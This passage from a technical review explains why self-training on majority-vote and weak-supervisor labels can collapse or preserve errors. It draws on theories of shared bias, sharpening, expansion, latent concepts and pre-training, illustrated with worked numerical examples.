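Labels can also become less useful as the model changes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current solutions with majority answers from the original model. These older labels were right on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for the current model's labels, but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current labels. Two-stage schemes also keep labels fixed during each round, so they may lose some useful signal in the same way, although fixed labels made the long runs described earlier more stable.

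### How a shared bias takes over

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines why the collapse happens only with large training sets. Some of a model's weights affect mainly one question, while others shift the answers to all questions in the same way, for example towards a particular format or number. When a model trains on $N$ questions, each question supplies only $1/N$ of the training signal, but a weight shared by all the questions receives the signal from every one of them.

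Ding first analyses a simple model with yes-or-no questions, half of which lean each way. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability $p$, and majority voting uses three sampled answers. The average pull towards "yes" is then

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

If one question has a "yes" probability of 60% and another has 40%, their pulls are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random noise in training then raises these probabilities to 65% and 45%, the pulls become 0.068 and −0.025. Together they push the shared weight further towards "yes", so the small bias begins to reinforce itself.

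The same nudge shrinks when the answers are confident. If the two probabilities start at 90% and 10% and rise to about 92% and 12%, the pulls are 0.062 and −0.080, so their sum moves the shared weight back. In this model, a shared bias grows only while enough answers are undecided, with "yes" probabilities between about 21% and 79%.

Two processes therefore compete. Each question gradually settles on its own favoured answer, but this takes longer when the training signal is divided among more questions. Meanwhile the shared bias grows at a speed that does not depend on the number of questions. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number,

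$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

The size of the initial random bias is $\delta$, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared weight moves each answer. $G$ measures how much the bias can grow before the questions settle. $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain, and zero when the model starts out confident enough in every answer.

In one set of simulations, $\lambda$ was 0.1 and the model initially gave its favoured answers a probability of about 62%. The critical number of questions was about 536. With fewer, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80%. With more, the model gave the same answer to every question, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward it gave itself rose to nearly 100%. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable on small sets but not on large ones.

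Ding tested the cause directly in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, it scored each input, scored it again with the two halves swapped, and took the difference, which cancelled any bias that pushed every answer the same way. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

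This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but it comes from a small network on a simple task. Ding tested no pretrained language model, and the theory was not accurate enough to identify which networks were safe. Its best predictions of whether most runs would collapse were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that the theory predicted would be almost completely stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

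Ding also tried a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across questions. The reward stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned a different rule that applied to many questions but was unrelated to the task. Checking for a single repeated answer would miss this kind of failure.

### Where the two explanations differ

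Both studies attribute the danger to errors shared across questions. Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared error early in the training of real language models, which helps explain why majority labels work at first. Ding shows how a bias too small to notice at the start could grow until it determines every answer. Neither study measured shared errors in a pretrained language model as it collapsed, so the link between the two explanations is still a conjecture.

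The two papers also differ on whether scale helps, because they vary different quantities. Wilson and colleagues favor larger batches, because unrelated errors cancel within each update, and they recommend fresh and varied questions. In Ding's simulations, batch size made little difference, since a batch 16 times as large multiplied the critical number of questions by only 2.2. A larger training set made collapse more likely because the shared bias had longer to grow. Varied questions may therefore improve individual updates without preventing collapse over a long run.

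### Errors copied from a weak supervisor

Both studies used reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answers, without a weak supervisor, so applying their results to weak supervision is an inference. A single weak supervisor may well make the same kind of mistake on many questions. If it ignores the word "twice" in the roommates problem, it probably ignores it elsewhere, and each wrong solution would teach the strong model to do the same. Arithmetic slips are more likely to cancel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that weak teachers often have systematic biases in practice.

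The agreement filter removes most slips but not the misreadings that both models share, so it reduces the number of errors but could make those that remain more alike. How much harm the surviving wrong answers do, about a tenth on GSM8K, may depend on whether they are scattered slips or one repeated misunderstanding. Label accuracy alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

Adding more weak supervisors may not reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simplified student model that disagreements between supervisors give no information about such an error.

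Fine-tuning may also copy errors more readily than reinforcement learning. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recognition model on another model's transcripts, some of which contained mistakes. Fine-tuning reproduced nearly all of the wrong words. Reinforcement learning with the same transcripts reproduced between 27% and 68% of them, depending on how many errors a transcript contained. It copied fewer because it can reinforce a wrong word only if the model being trained already produces that word. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning copied almost as many errors as fine-tuning alone.

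Yang and colleagues' scheme also fine-tunes the strong model before its second stage. A repeated mistake in the filtered solutions could therefore become common in the model's own samples and then be selected by the vote that labels the contrastive pairs. The speech results make this plausible, but they come from a different task, where the teacher was more accurate than the student.

Preference pairs have received less direct study. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO on new pairs that the model creates during training. Its bound on the trained model's error includes the full share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. The bound does not account for errors cancelling across questions, so it cannot show whether they cancel in DPO.

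Researchers could test this on GSM8K or MATH by applying Wilson and colleagues' split-half comparison to the two-stage schemes. They would compute one update from the filtered weak solutions on half of the questions and another from gold solutions on the other half. The gold solutions would need to match the weak ones in style, because a difference in wording is also shared across questions. If the corrected cosine between the two updates were still clearly below 1, the supervisor's errors would probably be adding up. The same comparison would work for contrastive pairs, with one set marked by the vote and the other by gold answers.

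## Theory: when self-selection can and cannot help

Mathematical models of weak supervision seem to give conflicting answers about whether a strong model can correct the labels it trains on. In one, the strong model corrects its teacher's errors because it treats similar inputs alike. In another, training on the majority answer makes the model certain of that answer, whether or not it is right. In a third, some error remains no matter how much data is used. Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about how training on one question affects the answers to others.

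### Correcting a teacher through similar cases

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a student classifier whose teacher mislabels some inputs and leaves others unlabelled. If the student gives similar inputs the same answer, it cannot copy one of the teacher's mistakes without also getting similar inputs wrong. If the teacher labelled most of those similar inputs correctly, copying the mistake makes the student fit its training labels worse.

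The theory gives each input a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student is robust at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same answer as the input itself. Take all the inputs that share one true answer, and call them good if the teacher labelled them correctly and bad if it did not. Expansion is the condition that the good inputs have enough bad neighbours. For any group $U$ of good inputs that makes up more than a small fraction $q$ of them,

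$$\text{share of bad inputs with a neighbour in } U \;>\; c \times \text{share of good inputs in } U$$

If $c$ is close to 1, any half of the good inputs has neighbours among about half of the bad ones. The condition only has to hold for groups of inputs that some possible student would answer correctly and robustly.

In a small invented example, eight film reviews are all positive. The teacher labels six correctly and calls the other two, A and B, negative. Three of the good reviews are neighbours of A, and the other three are neighbours of B. A student that always answers neighbours alike has to treat each group of four as a unit:

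| Student's answers | Disagreements with the teacher's labels | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups positive | 2 | 0 |
| One group positive, one negative | 4 | 4 |
| Both groups negative | 6 | 8 |

Training favours the fewest disagreements, so the student labels all eight reviews positive and corrects both of the teacher's mistakes. If A and B were neighbours only of each other, the student could label both negative and match every label from the teacher. Expansion would then fail, because no good review would have a bad neighbour.

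For a fully robust student, the bound that Lang and colleagues prove becomes

$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate. The last term comes from the bad inputs. When the student gets one of these right, it adds to the disagreement but not to the true error. If the student is right on a fraction $h$ of the bad inputs, its true error is therefore at most the disagreement plus $\alpha(1-2h)$. The theorem's other conditions ensure that the student is right on at least three quarters of the good inputs, and expansion then makes $h$ at least $\tfrac{3}{4}c$. In the example, $\alpha$ and the disagreement are both 25% and $c$ is about 1, so the bound is about 12.5%, half the teacher's error rate. The student's actual error is zero.

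A similar argument covers inputs that the teacher left unlabelled, which resemble the questions that a filter discards. Suppose the student gets a fraction $u$ of them wrong. Its wrong answers carry over to good neighbours and its right answers to bad neighbours, and both create disagreements with the teacher. If the unlabelled inputs have enough neighbours of both kinds, then

$$u \le \frac{\text{disagreement} - c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}$$

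unless $u$ is already below the small fraction $q$. With $c$ at 1, $\alpha$ at 25% and a disagreement of 30%, the student gets at most 10% of the unlabelled inputs wrong. A strong model may therefore learn to answer a discarded question if the filter has kept similar ones. This is less likely when a filter removes most of a topic, as Shi and colleagues' strictest thresholds did with counting and probability.

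Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier that used text representations from SentenceBERT, a pre-trained model. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 supplied the neighbours.

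| True class | Estimated $c$ | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student's errors are the worst of five runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem. The student corrected its teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but not on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word. Two classes are too few to show that expansion predicts correction. The estimates of $c$ are also uncertain because the researchers used a heuristic to search for the worst-connected group, which is computationally intractable to find.

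The type of student also matters. A classifier that only counts words could fit the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then repeat all the teacher's mistakes and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

Earlier theories of this kind required the student to almost never give neighbouring inputs different answers. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, but expansion must then still hold after a small share of the links between neighbours are removed.

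The theory still requires the teacher to label more than half of each class correctly. In Yang and colleagues' run on MATH with Llama2-7b, more than half of the labels were wrong even after filtering. The theory's notion of neighbours also fits mathematics less well than film reviews. Rewording a problem keeps its answer, but changing a number usually changes the answer even if the method is the same. Expansion would have to link problems by method rather than by final answer, which the theorem does not cover.

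### Why the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues analyse the majority-vote reward on one question at a time, with a penalty for moving away from the model's current behaviour. As in the theory behind DPO, the best response to this reward has an exact form. It multiplies each solution's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward (1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other) and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its new probability is

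$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The result is simpler in odds, the probability of the majority answer divided by the probability of all the others:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds by the same number, which is always above 1, so $p$ approaches 1 whether or not the answer is correct.

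Consider two questions with $\beta$ set to 1, so that each round multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On the clip question, the model gives the right answer, 72, 40% of the time, and no other answer is as common. On the roommates question, it gives the wrong answer, 30, 40% of the time and the right answer, 25, only 20% of the time. The table shows how often a single solution is right:

| Round | Clip question, majority right | Roommates question, majority wrong | Average accuracy |
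|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 5.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 2.3% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.3% | 49.7% |

Average accuracy rises from 30% to nearly 50%, although the model has not corrected any majority answer and now almost never gives the right answer to the roommates question. In this theory, self-training can make a single attempt at most as accurate as a majority vote before training, which is 50% here.

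The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes real progress. To check this, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four MATH-500 problems, drawing 1,024 solutions at every step. The majority answers kept their lead throughout, rising from between 7% and 15% of the votes to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. With only eight solutions per vote, as in the researchers' main experiments, a less common answer can sometimes win a close contest, so the initial favourite is likely but not certain to take over.

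The derivation also measures the penalty from the latest model in each round. If training measured it from the original model instead, the formula would apply only once, and the majority share in the example would stop at 64%. This limits the share only if the penalty is strong. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a single application raises the share from 40% to 99.99%.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reach the same conclusion without relying on the penalty. They treat training as a continuous series of tiny steps and give every possible answer its own adjustable score. For a majority answer with probability $p$ and other answers with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, their equations reduce to

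$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\Big[(1-p)^2 + \sum_j q_j^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is positive until $p$ reaches 1, so the majority answer always gains. This result assumes a negligible penalty and ignores that a real language model uses the same weights for all its answers.

Both groups also considered rewards other than majority voting, and He and colleagues sketch an argument that many other confidence rewards have the same effect, because they give more reward to solutions that are already more probable under the model. Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding solutions whose intermediate steps already point to their own final answer. A far larger share of steps did so in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. But this signal also comes from the model's own probabilities, and it added little in their tests. Qwen2.5 3B scored 68.2% on MATH-500 with the new reward and 67.8% with majority voting,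 a difference of two problems.

Fixing the labels in advance does not rule out damage either. In one test, He and colleagues drew eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions, took a single majority vote on each question, and made 1,024 updates using only those stored solutions and rewards. The model came to match its majority answers completely, while its accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. The setting was deliberately extreme. Shafayat and colleagues' stable runs also used fixed labels, but their model kept writing new solutions as it trained. Two-stage schemes train on stored solutions too, but with different losses, so this experiment is a reason for caution but doesn't directly predict how they will behave.

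The sharpening theorem cannot explain that fall to zero, or a model that gives the same answer to every question. If the model simply converged on its initial majority answer to each question, it would still be right wherever that answer was right. The theorem also cannot explain improvements in the majority vote itself, such as the one Wilson and colleagues measured on MATH-500. Both kinds of change require training on some questions to affect the answers to others.

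### Hidden concepts and an error that data does not remove

Somerstep and colleagues assume that a strong model already contains several ways of answering, which they call latent concepts. A concept might be a persona or a way of reading a type of problem. Given a question $x$, the model works out which concept probably applies and answers accordingly:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k)$$

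Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the weight on concept $k$, and $p(y \mid x, k)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under that concept. Training should change the weights and leave the answers within each concept alone. The strong model and its weak supervisor each have one half of what is needed:

| | Weights on the concepts | Answers within each concept |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | Wrong | Right |
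| Weak supervisor | Right | Flawed |
| Goal | Right | Right |

In the group's earlier pirate example, the weak answers supplied the right persona, and GPT-3.5 supplied the right actor.

Training on weak labels mixes the two sources of error. Suppose the correct output is the number 10. The strong model uses the right concept half the time, giving 10, and a wrong one the other half, giving 20, so its average is 15. The weak supervisor uses a flawed version of the right concept and gives 12. A model that fits a compromise between the two ends up between 12 and 15. More data makes the compromise more precise without moving it to 10. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an error of this kind remains when models predict numbers, and they expect the same for language models. The two errors could cancel if one were positive and the other negative, but nothing in the training makes that likely.

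Relabelling works differently. The strong model reads a few weak solutions in its prompt, infers which concept they illustrate, and writes its own answer. The new labels follow

$$q_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k \hat q(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k)$$

The strong model now produces the answers within each concept, so the weak supervisor's flaws no longer affect them directly. But $\hat q(k \mid x)$ is only the strong model's estimate of the right concept weights, and any error in that estimate carries over to the labels.

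Suppose the strong model initially gives the intended concept a weight of 10%, and each weak example is four times as likely under that concept as under the only alternative. Four examples multiply the odds by 4⁴, or 256, from 1:9 to about 28:1. The intended concept then has a weight of 96.6%, and 3.4% of the new labels come from the wrong concept. Relabelling a million more questions with four examples each leaves that 3.4% unchanged, because every new label has the same chance of being wrong.

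More examples in the prompt would help in this case, but not if the weak supervisor's mistakes make its solutions fit the wrong concept better than the intended one. If each example were half as likely under the intended concept as under the alternative, four examples would lower the intended concept's weight from 10% to 0.7%. For example, a supervisor that always ignores the word "twice" could mislead a strong model in this way about how to read the problems.

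Somerstep and colleagues propose an alternative that takes only the sound half from each source:

1. Fit a mixture of concepts to the strong model's original outputs, which gives the right answers within each concept.
2. Fit another mixture to the weak supervisor's outputs, which gives the right weights.
3. Match each weak concept to the most similar concept in the original mixture. This step compares the weak supervisor's outputs with those of the weak model before it learned the task, if they are available.
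4. Combine the strong model's answers with the weak supervisor's weights.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the correct answers as both datasets grow, but only under demanding conditions. Someone has to know the mathematical form of the concepts, different mixtures must never produce the same data, and each flawed concept must be closer to its own counterpart than to any other. For one common model of text, the proof also requires that each hidden state can produce a word that no other state can. Nobody has such a description of the concepts behind written mathematics. Somerstep and colleagues present the procedure as evidence that better methods could exist, not as a method to use.

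The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on a task with obvious concepts, in which GPT-4o-mini had to learn a persona from weak models such as Falcon 7B and Gemma 2B. Training on the weak answers taught the persona but made the model less accurate. Relabelling preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. In the new procedure, they clustered the strong model's own outputs, picked the cluster most similar to the weak answers, and fine-tuned the model on it. The resulting model had the persona and kept its accuracy.

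This simplified version is a form of selection because the weak data only determine which of the strong model's outputs to keep. Yang and colleagues similarly train on the strong model's solutions that passed the agreement filter. But matching a final answer is a much cruder test than matching a concept, because two models can get the same answer from different interpretations of a problem.

The inconsistency theorem applies to direct training on weak labels and to relabelling from weak examples in the prompt. It does not cover the agreement filter, the later vote or the contrastive pairs, each of which could reduce or increase the remaining error. The theorem also does not show that the error is large, and on GSM8K with Mistral-7b as the supervisor, Yang and colleagues' complete scheme matched the strong ceiling.

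### What pre-training contributes

All these theories assume the strong model already has useful knowledge or good representations. Yao and colleagues examine where that advantage comes from. In their setup, the correct rule is a single direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the weak supervisor's direction is partly right. They represent pre-training by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most.

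Without pre-training, the strong model starts in a random direction, which in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the correct one. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, the model makes essentially no progress on the hard rules considered, even with gold labels, and ends up worse than its weak supervisor.

With enough relevant pre-training, the model starts near the correct direction. Training on weak labels then pulls it closer, until its squared distance from the correct direction reaches a floor of at most

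$$\frac{7\,\delta\,G}{\mu} + \frac{2\,\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

The first term comes from random noise in the individual updates, which $G$ measures, and it shrinks as the step size $\delta$ decreases. The second comes from the supervisor's bias $\phi$. A stronger pull $\mu$ towards the correct direction reduces both terms. Halving the bias cuts the second term to a quarter, but more training does not remove it.

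The proof guarantees this only for a start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function that turns the direction into an answer. In simulations, starts up to about 50 degrees away also worked. A student that started close enough quickly overtook its supervisor, but with further training its error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level. This is expected because a student that fits the weak labels perfectly in this setting becomes a copy of its supervisor, so it keeps its advantage only if training stops early enough.

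Yao and colleagues also tested 154 versions of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, saved at different points in pre-training. Models with about 1 billion parameters from the same families supplied the weak labels, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would judge more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions were no more accurate than their supervisors, but later versions were, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated.

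Models learned better from weak labels when a linear classifier could read the right answers more accurately from their internal activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, this accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well different versions learned. The experiment's design produces part of that link, because the researchers froze each model and trained only a linear layer on top of it. The study did not test mathematics, where a model has to write a solution as well as recognize a good one.

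### What connects one question to another

Apart from the sharpening results, each theory gives training on one question some way to affect the answers to others:

| Theory | What connects questions | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | The student answers similar inputs alike | Correct labels on similar inputs can outweigh them |
| Sharpening | Nothing | The model becomes certain of each wrong answer |
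| Hidden concepts | The same set of concepts produces every answer | They can shift the model towards the wrong concept on many questions |
| Pre-training | All answers depend on one learned direction | Their shared bias limits how close the model gets to the correct rule |

These results can all hold for the same model. Suppose it misreads the roommates problem but answers most similar problems correctly. Training on that problem alone would strengthen the misreading, as the sharpening theorem predicts. Also training on the similar problems could correct it, as in the expansion theory. But if the model misreads nearly every problem that contains "twice", the similar problems have wrong labels too. Training the model to treat them alike then spreads the error, and in the hidden-concept theory those labels are evidence for the wrong reading.

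The theories also differ on whether the labels can change. Expansion works because the teacher's labels are fixed, so a student that gives one answer to everything would disagree with most of them. When a model trains on its current majority answers, the labels change with the model, so it can give one answer to everything without disagreeing with them. Consistency between similar questions is then not enough to prevent this, which fits the collapse of models trained to give the same answer to reworded questions.

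Two-stage schemes fall between these cases. In the first stage, the weak supervisor's answers limit which labels can enter the training set. In Yang and colleagues' second stage, the strong model's vote alone determines which answer to prefer. The expansion theory therefore applies better to the first stage and the sharpening theory to the second. The vote is most likely to help if the first stage has corrected the strong model's common misreadings, because the contrastive pairs will reinforce any that remain.
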